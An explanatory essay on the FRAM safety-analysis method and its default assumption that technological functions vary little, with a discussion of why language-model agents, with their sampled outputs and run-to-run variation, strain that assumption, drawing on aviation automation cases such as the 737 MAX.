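# Human, technological and organisational functions in FRAM, and where language-model agents fit

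## How FRAM describes work and its variation

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a safety-engineering method for modelling work. An analyst breaks an activity down into the functions needed for it to succeed, notes how they depend on one another, and asks how ordinary variation in several of them could combine to produce an unplanned result. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel first described it in 2004 as the Functional Resonance Accident Model. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), a literature review that Hollnagel co-wrote, traces the change of name to early meetings of FRAM's users, who concluded that it was a method rather than a model and that it suited complex work in general, not only accidents. Of the 193 documents in the review, far more concern aviation than any other field. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's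 aviation agency, has since issued its own guidance on the method, *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024).

FRAM classes functions as human, organisational or technological, according to who or what performs them. Each type has a default expectation about how much its performance varies, and technological functions are expected to vary little. An analyst modelling a team that includes a language-model agent, which is a language model that works through a task over many steps using software tools, has to say how the agent's work varies, and the three types offer the only ready-made answers. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a coding agent at work inside an AI company. One function in their model, "To generate and execute code changes", is performed by the agent and the software that runs it.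 The default of low variability did not fit this function, so the researchers overrode it. Whether that was the right solution depends on the fairly specific meanings that "function" and "variability" have in FRAM.

### Functions and their six aspects

A function is whatever has to be done to produce a result. The analyst names it with a verb phrase, such as "to triage a patient" or "to start a pump", without specifying how or by what means the work gets done. *A brief Guide on how to use the FRAM* (Hollnagel, 2018) gives examples of human, organisational and technological functions. People fill a glass with water, an emergency room treats incoming patients, and a technical system (such as a washing machine or an "intelligent" assistant) does its work alone or together with people. Hollnagel keeps the three categories "mainly for practical reasons" and claims no deep theory for them. The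 description should follow the work as people actually do it, which often differs from what managers imagine or manuals describe, so the best source is usually an interview with somebody who does the job.

The guide's example is making cup noodles. The instructions are to tear the lid half open, pour in boiling water up to the line, close the lid and weigh it down, wait two or three minutes, stir and eat. The analyst turns these steps into functions and describes each function by up to six aspects. An aspect is always written as a noun phrase because it stands for a thing or a state, not an activity.

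| Aspect | What it records | Example from the noodles |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what the function transforms | "Noodles covered with boiling water" starts the waiting |
| Output | The result of the function | "Tender noodles" result from the waiting |
| Precondition | A state that must hold before the function can begin | "Lid half open", before anyone can pour |
| Resource | Something the function needs or uses up while it runs | A clock or timer for the waiting, which the guide leaves out for simplicity |
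| Control | Whatever supervises or regulates the function: a plan, a procedure, a program, other people's expectations | "Filling guidance" for the pouring |
| Time | Limits on duration, deadline or order | "2–3 minutes" for the waiting |

An input starts a function, while a precondition must be met before the function can start but does not start it. For example, an open lid is a precondition for pouring water into a cup, but it does not cause anyone to pour. Hollnagel does not insist on a strict classification of borderline cases, as long as the item appears somewhere in the model. A function does not need all six aspects, but an analyst who fills in only inputs and outputs produces an ordinary flow chart.

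### Couplings, models and instantiations

Two functions in a FRAM model are linked automatically when the output of one has the same name as an aspect of the other. This link is called a coupling. For example, "lid half open" is the output of opening the lid and a precondition of pouring the water, so those two functions are coupled. One function can feed several others. In the noodle model, reading the instructions provides the control for three functions.

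Linking functions this way also shows the analyst what is missing from the model. Every input, precondition, resource, control and time condition of a function under study must be the output of another function. When the time condition "2–3 minutes" is first added to the noodle model, no function produces it, so the analyst has to add "To read the instructions". The analyst later adds boiling the water, which is only implied by the instructions on the lid. The third version of the model has nine functions.

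A model could keep growing like this forever, so the analyst limits it with background functions, which he or she assumes will hold steady for as long as the activity lasts. A background function usually needs only an output. That output can be steady and still wrong. The lid may give the wrong waiting time, but the print will not change while the noodles soften. The label "background" describes a function's role in one particular model and is independent of the three types, so a person's competence and a written procedure can both be background functions. If a background function turns out to vary, the analyst has to move it to the foreground and describe it properly.

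A finished model shows potential couplings, meaning all the dependencies that could matter in a typical case. To show which couplings become actual in one situation or under one set of conditions, the analyst makes an instantiation. For example, when somebody who has made these noodles a hundred times does not read the lid, the coupling between reading and waiting does not become actual. ICAO loosely compares instantiations to the frames of a film strip. A function can be "upstream" of another (earlier, and able to affect it) or "downstream" of it only in an instantiation, because only an instantiation has a definite order of events.

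### The four principles

FRAM rests on four principles, the most basic of which is that success and failure have the same origins. People choose an action because they expect it to work, and it mostly does. When it doesn't, they are doing much the same thing as before. Investigators usually look for a broken part or a wrong act because they assume that failures happen differently from successes. Hollnagel rejects this assumption, so a FRAM study of an accident starts with a model of the activity when it goes well.

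The principle of approximate adjustments explains why this is so. No procedure covers every condition of real work, so those who do the work keep adjusting it to the time, tools and information they have. Because these are also limited or uncertain, the adjustments are approximate, though usually close enough. Hollnagel lists individuals, groups and organisations as making these adjustments, and does not include machines.

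In FRAM, outcomes can also be emergent. The variation in a single function is rarely large enough to explain an accident, or even to count as a failure, but variation in two or more functions can combine to produce a disproportionately large outcome, good or bad. There may therefore be no single faulty component for an analyst to find.

Functional resonance, the last of the four, gives the method its name. A bridge can swing widely under a small push if the push repeats at the right frequency. Similarly, everyday variations too small to notice individually can reinforce one another until their combined effect is noticeable, or they can cancel one another out. According to the glossary on the FRAM website, functional resonance differs from stochastic resonance, in which random noise lifts a weak signal above the threshold of detection. The variation in functional resonance is not random and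 follows regularities characteristic of each type of function.

### How an output can vary

FRAM analysts describe the variability of a function's output and pay less attention to the performance behind it. Hollnagel's reason is that variation in performance does not affect downstream functions if the output stays the same. For example, a cook can stir noodles with either hand without changing the result.

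An output can vary for three reasons. Internal, or endogenous, variability comes from the performer. A person may be tired or have a biased view of the situation, and a machine may wear out or be too complicated for anyone to understand fully. External, or exogenous, variability comes from the conditions of work, such as pressure from colleagues, poor maintenance or a change in regulations. Variability also comes from coupling, where an upstream function delivers something late or in poor shape and the downstream function varies as a result. Hollnagel regards coupling as the main reason for variability, and the study of resonance depends on it.

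The analyst first records an output's variation on two scales, timing and precision. An output can arrive too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. Precision depends on what the receiving function needs, so the same output can be precise for one function and imprecise for another. A precise output meets those needs, so it adds no variability downstream and may reduce it. An acceptable output is usable, but the receiving function has to adjust. An imprecise output is incomplete, wrong, ambiguous or misleading, and the receiving function has to interpret or check it, using time and effort that should have gone elsewhere.

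ICAO illustrates the scale with the example of making coffee. If someone seats the filter badly, the output "filter in place" is imprecise, and the filter and coffee powder may fall down at a later step. Usually this doesn't happen, because whoever makes the coffee checks the filter again and straightens it, and this downstream adjustment damps the upstream variation.

These scales are coarse. The FRAM glossary also has an elaborate version with ten dimensions, including duration, direction, force and sequence. ICAO's guidance allows analysts to attach numerical data to functions and to draw random values from distributions. Hollnagel's guide describes variability only in words, on the grounds that there is no generally accepted way to quantify it.

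FRAM distinguishes potential from actual variability, much as it distinguishes a model from an instantiation. Potential variability is how an output might vary across a range of conditions, while actual variability is how one should reasonably expect it to vary under the particular conditions of one instantiation. Only actual variability belongs in an analysis of resonance. Hollnagel advises analysts to describe potential variability before choosing a scenario, because choosing one too early narrows what they think to look for. By default, how readily potential variability becomes actual depends on the type of function. Technological functions, for example, stay steady as long as their operating conditions are normal.

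### What a language-model agent is

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components of an agent: a language model, instructions, and tools for fetching information or taking action. Software runs the model in a loop until an exit condition is met. The model has to control the course of the work, so a chatbot that only answers a question does not qualify as an agent. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the same loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating. In its example, an agent files the receipts from a business trip and the expense system flags a hotel bill as too high. The agent does not know the limit, so it may stop and ask whether to look up the company's expense policy before it tries again.

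Chance enters as the model generates text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, the scores are converted into probabilities, and the software typically draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe how a small difference in wording can grow into a different course of action. The agent's software reads the finished text as an action, the action brings back an observation, and the observation is added to the model's input for the next round. Given the same message from a customer who wants a refund, the agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third.

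The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so a model call will repeat exactly if the generator's state, the model, the input text and the numerical environment are all the same. In ordinary use they seldom are. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that hosted models can give different answers even when the software always picks the most probable token. The main cause is that server load affects how many requests the machine processes together. This changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sums. Web pages and databases also change between runs, and as Hydari and Iqbal point out, no setting of the random generator can prevent this.

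FRAM's vocabulary can describe all of this without much strain. The random draw is internal variability. Server load is external if the performer is the model alone and internal if the performer is the whole hosted service, so the analyst has to decide where the performer ends. The customer's message reaches the agent as an input and the company's instructions reach it as a control, both through couplings. Although the draw is random, its probabilities depend on the text in the model's context, so differences between runs can still have a pattern. The glossary's statement that the variation is not random is therefore probably only a small obstacle.

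The level of detail makes more difference. Suppose two runs of the refund agent take different routes and both pay the right amount on time. In a model with the single function "to settle a refund request", the output has not varied. An analyst who splits that function in two, making "to check the account" a separate function, will find that the output of the check came late or not at all in one of the runs.

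## How the three function types got their default variability

Safety specialists were sorting the causes of accidents into technical, human and organisational ones long before FRAM, and Hollnagel kept the labels for practical reasons. The default levels of variability came later. In the first version of the method, from 2004, a function's type determined which working conditions could disturb it, and a technological function could vary as much as a human one. FRAM's users criticised that scheme at workshops in 2008 and 2009, and its replacement included the idea that technology is normally stable.

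### From kinds of failure to kinds of function

Macchi (2010), in *A Resilience Engineering approach for the evaluation of performance variability*, divides the history of industrial safety assessment into an age of technology, an age of human factors and an age of safety management. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island belongs to the age of human factors. Hollnagel (2008) writes in the lecture slides *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)* that the accident showed how much depended on people and led to many new methods for assessing human reliability.

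By then "human, technology, organisation", or MTO, was also the name of an accident investigation method. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on developments in accident investigation methods* (2008) presents it as suitable for most incidents the nuclear industry investigates, in which the parts of the system are fairly loosely connected and easy to describe. The study recommends FRAM for systems that are tightly connected and hard to describe.

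In the older methods, the three labels described things that had failed. In his slides, Hollnagel says that the domino model of 1930 attributes accidents to failures of technical, human or organisational components, and that the Swiss cheese model of 1990 attributes them to the gradual weakening of such components. In *Analysis of Comair flight 5191 with the Functional Resonance Accident Model* (2008), Hollnagel, Pruchnicki and colleagues reject this way of explaining accidents. They studied a crash in which a jet took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. They explain the crash as a combination of many ordinary variations. For example, the crew's papers lacked a notice about a closed taxiway, the chart numbered a taxiway differently from the sign beside it, and one controller was doing all the air traffic work.

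An analyst who thinks this way needs to know how technology, people and organisations each vary when nothing has broken. Early FRAM studies did not always separate the three. In *The Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Accident*, Woltjer and Hollnagel (2007) examined a crash in which a worn mechanical part in the tail failed, and described the functions involved as the work of "joint human, technical, and organizational systems".

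The older methods also assumed that every element of a system is bimodal, meaning it either works or fails. FRAM kept this assumption for technology but dropped it for people and organisations. Under the "bimodal principle" in the FRAM glossary, last updated in 2016, a technological component either functions or has failed, while people and organisations do sometimes better and sometimes worse but never fail completely. According to the glossary, the principle becomes blurred in systems that depend on software, which can freeze, work intermittently or drift, but the components of these systems are still bimodal, and the systems only look different because nobody can describe them adequately. This defence is weak because FRAM describes the outputs of whole functions, and the output of a large program can get better or worse while every component is working.

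### The 2004 checklist

The first version of FRAM borrowed its treatment of variability from human reliability assessment, a field that estimates how likely people are to make errors. Critics said the field's early methods ignored the circumstances in which people work, so later methods added lists of circumstances to consider. Hollnagel used one such list, the Common Performance Conditions, in his 1998 Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) and again in FRAM. The idea was that performance becomes more variable as conditions get worse.

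Macchi lists eleven conditions:

- availability of resources
- training and experience
- quality of communication
- human–machine interaction and operational support
- availability of procedures and plans
- conditions of work, such as lighting and noise
- number of goals and conflict resolution
- available time and time pressure
- circadian rhythm and stress
- quality of team collaboration
- quality and support of the organisation

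The notes in École des Mines de Paris' *FRAM Workshop 2008* (2008) have a twelfth, "Learning of the organisation".

The analyst first decided whether a function was human, technological or organisational, because not every condition affects every type. Circadian rhythm, for example, affects only human functions, while the availability of resources affects both human and technological ones. In the matching that Macchi reproduces from Hollnagel's 2004 book, seven of the eleven conditions apply to a single type, and the other four (resources, communication, conditions of work and number of goals) apply to two types each.

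The analyst then rated each relevant condition as adequate, inadequate or unpredictable, and used the rating to determine the likely variability. An adequate condition meant small variability. An inadequate condition meant noticeable variability, or high variability if the condition was training, available time or the number of goals. An unpredictable condition meant high variability, or very high variability if the condition was available time.

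This second step does not depend on the type of function. If resources were inadequate, a human function and a technological function would both show "noticeable" variability. Macchi finds three faults in the scheme: it could not represent differences in how people, machines and organisations vary; it left out both the adjustments people make and the effects of coupling between functions; and it gave no rule for combining eleven ratings into one.

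### Doubts at the workshops

At the 2008 workshop in Sophia Antipolis, France, the complaints were mainly about what the checklist left out. Ivonne Herrera and Rogier Woltjer had used FRAM to analyse an incident in which a Boeing 737 came in much too low on its approach to Gardermoen in Norway. The Norwegian accident investigators generally liked the analysis, but found the lack of an "Other" condition limiting. In another session, Herrera and Camilla Tveiten similarly said that a checklist limits what analysts look for.

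The participants also discussed frequency and amplitude, the terms FRAM now uses to describe default variability. Rob Robson, from the health authority in Winnipeg, presented the case of a man who had fallen from a ladder and whose chest tubes were accidentally put into his liver. The doctor had recently immigrated and had received no introduction to the hospital. Robson listed the body that licenses doctors as one source of variability. Its approvals fluctuated slowly under political pressure, and over two years it had become much more willing to accept doctors trained abroad. Robson asked whether functions that vary so slowly and so little could still interact to produce a disproportionate effect.

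Somebody then questioned whether amplitude and frequency can be called high or low, since every function has its own scale. One answer was that people would probably notice a very high amplitude, so high and low must exist. Another was that changes in amplitude and frequency might be more interesting than their levels. Neither answer provides a common unit, and the present defaults still compare a nurse, a pump and a ministry on undefined scales.

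A year later Hollnagel himself was "not particularly keen" on the performance conditions and called them just a starting point, according to FRAM Workshop's *FRAM 2009 Impressions* (2009). These informal notes often do not identify the speaker, so they are better evidence of what troubled FRAM's users than of what they decided. In a discussion of accidents and risk management, participants found it hard to see how the conditions alone could capture variability in functions "ranging from technical to organisational". They asked whether there should be more parameters, and whether functions should be sensitive to the human, technological and organisational distinction at all, but the notes record no answer to either question.

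A session on air traffic control, led by Jörg Leonhardt and Luigi Macchi, came closer to the later default. According to the notes, the way a function is carried out affects its variability. A function carried out by a computer has little flexibility, while one carried out by an organisation has more. The session also included advice to model functions rather than persons, with the acknowledgement that analysts tend to do the opposite. It is not easy to follow that advice and also accept the claim about computers, which derives a function's variability from its performer.

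Flexibility is also different from variability. A worn valve has no flexibility but may open a little differently each time, and an experienced nurse can reach the same result in several ways. The remark about computers supports a default of low variability only if machines with one way of doing a job also do it the same way each time. That was probably a safe assumption for most equipment in an air traffic control room.

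Hollnagel's talk at the workshop suggested a different way to predict variability. He called a system tractable if people know how it works and can describe it, and said that tractable systems vary less than intractable ones. This principle does not depend on whether a person or a machine does the work. If it held for individual functions, an analyst would expect more variation from a program that nobody fully understands than from a simple clerical routine.

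### Macchi's case for stable technology

In his thesis, which Hollnagel supervised at Mines ParisTech, Macchi gives each function type a characteristic variability. Human functions vary with high frequency. Organisational functions vary with "high inertia": an organisation may write and revise its procedures well or badly, but it does so slowly, and the effects on daily work can be large. Technological functions are stable or degrade slowly.

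He argues that engineers design technology to be stable, reliable and predictable, and that however complex it is, "it can perform only as it is programmed to". If its makers have developed it correctly and its owners maintain it, it should not vary. It can still fail, and then the people around it have to adjust.

Macchi's thesis also argues that technological functions, though steady themselves, cannot absorb or damp variability from other functions because they cannot adjust to unplanned or unexpected demands. People can damp variability, and organisations provide the means to do so, such as training and up-to-date procedures.

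Macchi derives all this from the way technology is designed and cites no measurements for it. The step from "performs as programmed" to "does not vary" is also questionable, because a program can perform as programmed while picking its next action at random or responding very differently to two nearly identical inputs. Macchi tested his approach on a safety assessment of the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, a system that alerts German air traffic controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low. His premise is reasonable for such software, which compares an aircraft's position with stored data about terrain and airspace.

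The thesis also replaced the checklist by treating working conditions as functions. If a function needs a written procedure, the analyst adds a background function that produces it, such as "manage procedures", instead of rating "availability of procedures" on a separate list. The FRAM glossary now describes this as the method's normal practice.

Macchi scores what a function receives to estimate how much its output will vary. Scores range from +3 for something precise and on time, which gives the function the best chance to damp variability, to −3 for something imprecise and too late. The output's score is the median of these. In his example, a function receives two inputs that are acceptable but late (−1 each), a control that is precise but early (+2) and a precondition that is imprecise and late (−3). The median is −1, so the output will slightly increase variability downstream. Macchi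 admits that the numbers are an obvious oversimplification.

This rule is the same for all three types, so a technological function that gets poor inputs will have a poor output, however reliable the machine is. Macchi's claim that technology is stable can only apply to variation that originates in the machine, and an analyst still has to trace the variation that arrives through couplings.

### The default in its settled form

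Hollnagel's 2012 book, *FRAM*, has one chapter on identifying variability and another on aggregating it across functions. ICAO credits the book with consolidating the theory behind the method. Hollnagel's 2018 guide gives the default in full, with a rule about when potential variability becomes actual.

| Type of function | Default variability | When potential variability becomes actual |
|---|---|---|
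| Technological | No significant variability | Not while operating conditions are nominal |
| Human | High frequency, large amplitude | Always, unless working conditions are absolutely ideal |
| Organisational | Low frequency, large amplitude | Always, unless working conditions are absolutely ideal |

High frequency means that performance can change quickly or even abruptly, as when people react to what others do. Large amplitude means that performance can vary greatly, for better or worse. An organisation typically changes slowly, but its results may be very different after a change. The guide adds amplitude to Macchi's scheme, which distinguished people from organisations mainly by how fast they vary. Its description of the three types does not repeat the claim that technology cannot damp variability.

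Hollnagel says that technological functions can vary, but that FRAM considers them stable by default "unless there is reason to believe otherwise". A page later, he says that this default is adopted for simplicity and weakens the wording to "relatively stable". He also says that no type of function is immune to variation.

The guide itself gives several reasons to believe otherwise. Besides wear and poor maintenance, it lists overloading, misuse, faulty sensors and operation outside the design limits. It adds that the inner workings may be too complicated for anyone to understand, which Hollnagel considers "clearly the case for software systems". The guide therefore treats the complexity of software as a source of internal variability, which goes further than the glossary's description of it as a limit on what people can describe.

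Software could therefore qualify for the exception fairly often, but the rule in the table's last column makes no such exception. The rule makes sense for variation caused by overloading or bad maintenance, which are departures from nominal conditions. It makes much less sense for variation caused by a program's inner workings, which are the same in good conditions and bad. An analyst who decides that a piece of software varies in normal use has to set aside both the default and the rule, or the variation will disappear again when the analysis moves from the general model to a particular scenario.

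Hollnagel concludes from the defaults that the variability of human and organisational functions is of most interest. This is sensible advice for a team with limited time, but it directs attention away from technological functions. The team may never look for a "reason to believe otherwise" unless somebody already suspects the technology.

### What later users kept

ICAO's 2024 guidance repeats the three defaults in a few lines, calling technological functions "relatively stable". It omits the rule about nominal conditions and the clause allowing exceptions, and only the word "relatively" hints that there are any. The list begins with the word "Originally", which might suggest that the method has since changed, but the guidance names no later set of types. A safety manager who learned FRAM from this document alone would learn that technology is the stable type without learning that the method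 allows exceptions.

Software engineers have simplified the default further in *VDM-SL in action*, a paper by Tomohiro Oda, Shigeru Kusakabe and colleagues in Macedo and Pierce's *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022). They use FRAM diagrams to work out what a new computer system should do before they specify it in VDM-SL, a formal language. In their summary of FRAM, human activities often depart further from plan than technological ones, and organisational activities may depart further still. This merges frequency and amplitude into a single ranking with technology at the bottom. The summary also mentions no exceptions to this ranking, although the paper's introduction notes that an external server may fail to respond in time.

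The ranking suits the way Oda and colleagues use the method. In their main example, conference chairs spend a lot of time matching reviewers to submitted papers, and delays leave the reviewers too little time to judge the papers fairly. They propose a bidding system in which reviewers declare which papers they feel confident to review and the software suggests assignments. In a smaller example, an automatic style checker analyses new code, so programmers no longer have to wait for a review session unless the quality control team asks for one. In both cases, a technological function takes over work that had depended on busy people and removes a source of delay. This is a good design if the new function is as steady as assumed by default, but the diagrams would look the same if it were not.

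## Why people and organisations were seen as the ones that adjust

Macchi argues that engineers design technology to be stable, which is one reason for leaving adjustment to people and organisations. The other is that designers have to decide in advance what a machine will do, and work keeps producing situations nobody anticipated. Somebody then has to work out what to do instead, and for most of the history of automation only people could do this, alone or in organisations.

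### The gap between design and work

Jens Rasmussen, a control engineer concerned with the safety of nuclear power plants, made this argument in the 1980s. As Flach (2017) explains in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*, Rasmussen saw that automatic control was moving operators from running the plant directly to supervision, maintenance and planning. He expected that situations would eventually arise that the designers of the automatic systems had not anticipated and for which the programmed rules were inadequate. The operators would then have to notice the problem, diagnose it and make up new rules on the spot.

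The argument holds even if the machines are perfectly reliable. If designers automate the response to every situation they can foresee, people are left with the situations designers did not foresee, which become rarer and stranger as automation improves. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, point out a side effect in airliners, where cockpits have become so stable that crews get little practice with the surprises they still have to handle. In 2009 an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds, and the crew ditched it in the Hudson River. In 2010 an engine explosion on a Qantas A380 caused a series of further faults, which the crew managed successfully. The industry had anticipated bird strikes and engine failures, but not everything that followed from them in those circumstances, so both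 crews had to rely on their own experience.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had given a related warning about literal-minded machines in 1950. Woods (2025), in the slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, calls a system literal-minded if it cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Such a system does what is right according to its model, which may be dangerous if the model is wrong. For example, a thermostat next to a draughty window keeps heating a room that is already too warm.

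The people who are supposed to step in can have a wrong model too, of the world or of the machine. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes the kind of automation that makes stepping in hardest. It has the authority to act on its own, gives few signs of what it is doing or will do next, and is hard for its users to redirect.

Organisations also adjust, though more slowly, for example by rewriting procedures after an accident or changing how they train people.

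The case for people was also a reaction to how engineers had described them. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to the widespread habit of treating people as mechanical components of a work system, an analogy they trace back to Newton and to Julien Offray de La Mettrie's *Man a Machine* (1747). People judged as machine parts look unreliable because their performance varies. FRAM's principle of approximate adjustments treats that same variability as the reason work usually succeeds. Its supporters were correcting the description of people and had no particular need to re-examine that of machines.

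Leveson (2020) disputes Hollnagel's account of what engineers believe. Hollnagel calls the conventional approach to preventing accidents "Safety-I" and contrasts it with his own "Safety-II". In *Safety III*, Leveson draws on 40 years in safety engineering to argue that Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers do now or have done for at least 70 years. Her objection does not affect Rasmussen's argument, which depends only on the limits of foresight, but it is a good reason to check how machines behave instead of inferring it from an account of how engineers think.

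### Three claims about machines

Rasmussen and Wiener were concerned with adjustment, whereas FRAM's default is about variation. The idea that technology is the stable part of a system runs these together with a claim about the future, which makes three claims in all:

- Low variation: technology gives much the same output each time it does the same job.
- No adjustment: technology does not change how it works to fit the conditions.
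- No change over time: technology will behave tomorrow as it does today.

One could call the combination the machine-invariance assumption, although FRAM's own wording is weaker than that name suggests.

Any of these claims can be true of a machine when the others are false. A lottery machine produces different numbers at every draw, but it adjusts to nothing and works the same way for years. A program may give the same answer to a question all day and a different one after an overnight update. A car's cruise control adjusts the throttle, opening it uphill and closing it downhill, so the car's speed varies little.

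Cruise control also shows that "no adjustment" should be read more narrowly. It responds to hills because its designers provided for them, but a simple version cannot recognise that an icy road calls for a lower speed. Rasmussen and Wiener claim only that machines lack this second ability. Macchi makes the broader claim that technological functions cannot damp variability from elsewhere, but cruise control damps the effect of every hill. The reason he gives, that technology cannot adjust to unplanned or unexpected demands, supports only the narrower claim.

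| Source | Low variation | No adjustment | No change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macchi's thesis | Yes, if the technology is well made and maintained | Yes | Mostly, but technology may degrade slowly |
| Hollnagel's 2018 guide | Yes, as a default with exceptions | Implied: he names only individuals, groups and organisations as adjusting | Not claimed; he lists wear as a source of variability |
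| ICAO's guidance | Yes, in the weak form "relatively stable" | Not part of the default | Not part of the default |
| Rasmussen, as Flach reports him | Not claimed | Yes, in situations the designers did not foresee | Not claimed |
| Wiener, as Dekker and Woods use him | Not claimed | Yes, when the machine's model is wrong | Not claimed |

Macchi comes closest to holding all three claims. The strongest arguments, from Rasmussen and Wiener, support only the claim that people and organisations are the ones that adjust. They do not show that a machine's output varies little.

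When conditions change, a machine that cannot adjust will often fail to deliver what other functions need from it. A garden sprinkler on a timer, for example, delivers the same amount of water every day, which is too much after a week of rain and too little in a heatwave. In FRAM, the precision of an output depends on what the receiving function needs, so the sprinkler's precision varies although the amount of water does not. An analyst who accepts that a machine does not adjust should therefore expect low variation only where conditions are steady, or where the designers have provided for the changes.

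### Whether a machine can be a cognitive system

In 1983, two decades before FRAM, Hollnagel and David Woods proposed cognitive systems engineering, a way of studying people and machines by what they accomplish together. The abstract of *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999), a reprint of the 1983 paper, contrasts this approach with traditional studies of man-machine systems, which had mainly been about physical and physiological matters.

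In the 1983 definition that Flach quotes, a cognitive system pursues goals, manipulates symbols and uses knowledge of the world to guide itself. It is adaptive, can view a problem in more than one way, and uses knowledge of itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. Hollnagel and Woods say that people obviously qualify, that a man-machine system as a whole definitely does, and that machines are cognitive systems "potentially if not actually".

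They returned to the subject in two books, *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2005), which is mostly theory, and *Joint Cognitive Systems: Patterns in Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2006), which is mostly cases. Bade (2008), in the review *Cognitive systems*, quotes the first book's new definition of a cognitive system as one that can "modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is disorder, so an anti-entropic end is roughly the goal of keeping something orderly and under control despite disturbances. The new definition no longer mentions symbols or knowledge and is based only on what the system does.

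Whether a machine meets this definition depends mainly on what counts as experience. An ordinary autopilot corrects the aircraft's heading whenever it drifts, but it does so in the same way on its thousandth flight as on its first. If experience must have a lasting effect, this autopilot does not qualify. The German altitude warning system that Macchi studied does not qualify either, because it does not learn from its results. A spam filter that learns from the messages its user rejects more plausibly qualifies, since it changes its behaviour with experience and keeps an inbox in order.

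Baxter (2011), in the handbook entry *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, reads the definition in the same way, counting most living organisms, organisations and "some kinds of machines" as cognitive systems. He also points out that organisations are artefacts, because people design them for a purpose. This is a problem for Macchi's argument from design, because if an organisation can be designed and still adjust, being designed cannot be what prevents a machine from adjusting.

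A joint cognitive system is a larger unit made up of two or more people working together, or of a person using an artefact. For example, pilots preparing to land may set small markers on the airspeed dial, so that during the approach they only have to compare the needle with the markers instead of remembering the numbers. The pilots and the dial together keep track of the speed. According to Bade, the theory can also treat systems made up only of machines as joint cognitive systems.

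The tradition does not assume that machines are predictable, either. According to Baxter, its researchers choose to study joint systems that have at least one of three features: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact has a dynamic process that runs at its own pace, or the artefact is at least partly unpredictable. This unpredictability may come from an ambiguous design or from users who lack knowledge or training, so a machine that follows fixed rules can still be unpredictable to the people using it.

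Hollnagel and Woods doubted that machines would adapt well in practice. In a passage on adaptive interfaces that Bade quotes, they argue that controlling something requires a good model of it. People adapt to one another easily because each person is a good model of the others, but artefacts are poor models of their users. Hollnagel and Woods thought this was unlikely to improve "for the foreseeable future", so machine adaptation could not be a general solution, though it might work in narrow, well-understood settings. This was a 2005 forecast about how well technology would adapt to users, and the definition itself sets no such limit.

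FRAM's defaults are therefore narrower than the theory behind them. Woltjer and colleagues describe FRAM as a later stage of the same line of thought, with the same interest in functions over structures and in how performance varies. But FRAM assigns a function's type according to who or what performs it, whereas the 2005 definition of a cognitive system is based on what the system can do. So a learning program and a pump start with the same default in FRAM, although they differ greatly under that definition.

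Part of the explanation is practical. Someone who studies a cockpit as one joint system can leave open how much each part contributes, but a FRAM analyst has to estimate the variability of each function separately, and who or what performs the function is an easy clue. Flach complains that many people who take up cognitive systems engineering cannot resist breaking the larger system back down into human and technical components. Describing work as functions avoids this, but classifying those functions as human, technological or organisational brings the components back as predictors of variability.

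The forecast about adaptation probably mattered too. Most of the machines that safety analysts encountered in control rooms and cockpits did not meet the 2005 definition, and Hollnagel and Woods did not expect this to change soon. Treating all technology as steady by default would therefore have been wrong only occasionally.

### What happened in automated cockpits

Aviation is a good place to test these ideas because investigators examine its accidents in detail and airliners had highly automated cockpits decades before language models. Dekker and Woods use the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as their main example of a literal-minded machine. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the plane's nose down if the nose appeared to be rising too far. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that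 sensor gave false readings, the software responded correctly to them and pushed the nose down, even though the nose was not rising too far.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, faster than the pilots could counter with their electric trim switches. It could switch off after ten seconds, but as long as the false reading lasted, it came on again five seconds later. Before the first crash, pilots did not know MCAS existed, because neither the manuals nor the training named it.

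After the first crash, pilots received a new procedure for recovering control with a manual trim wheel. This was the kind of organisational adjustment that FRAM leads one to expect. The adjustment was approximate, and it proved inadequate in the second crash, when the aircraft was diving too fast for the wheel to work. The pilots' only other option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS.

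The software gave the same response to the same reading each time, which fits "low variation", and it could not detect that the reading was wrong, which fits "no adjustment". The case fits less well with the claim that technology stays the same over time. A pilot who moved to the MAX from an earlier 737 was flying a familiar type of aircraft that now did something new. Because the manufacturer made the change, a FRAM analyst could attribute it to an organisational function, but the pilot would still have been wrong to expect the old behaviour.

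Mumaw's *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* distinguishes cases in which automation fails from cases in which it "performs as designed" and a safety event happens anyway. For the latter, Mumaw proposes a better interface that shows the crew the automation's state and goal, whether its data are valid, how close it is to its limits and how to intervene. This distinction can be used to defend FRAM's default assumption that technological functions are stable under nominal conditions. On this view, the machines in such accidents were stable, the conditions were unforeseen, and the problem was in the coupling between machine and crew. A faulty sensor doesn't contradict the default either, because a fault is outside nominal conditions.

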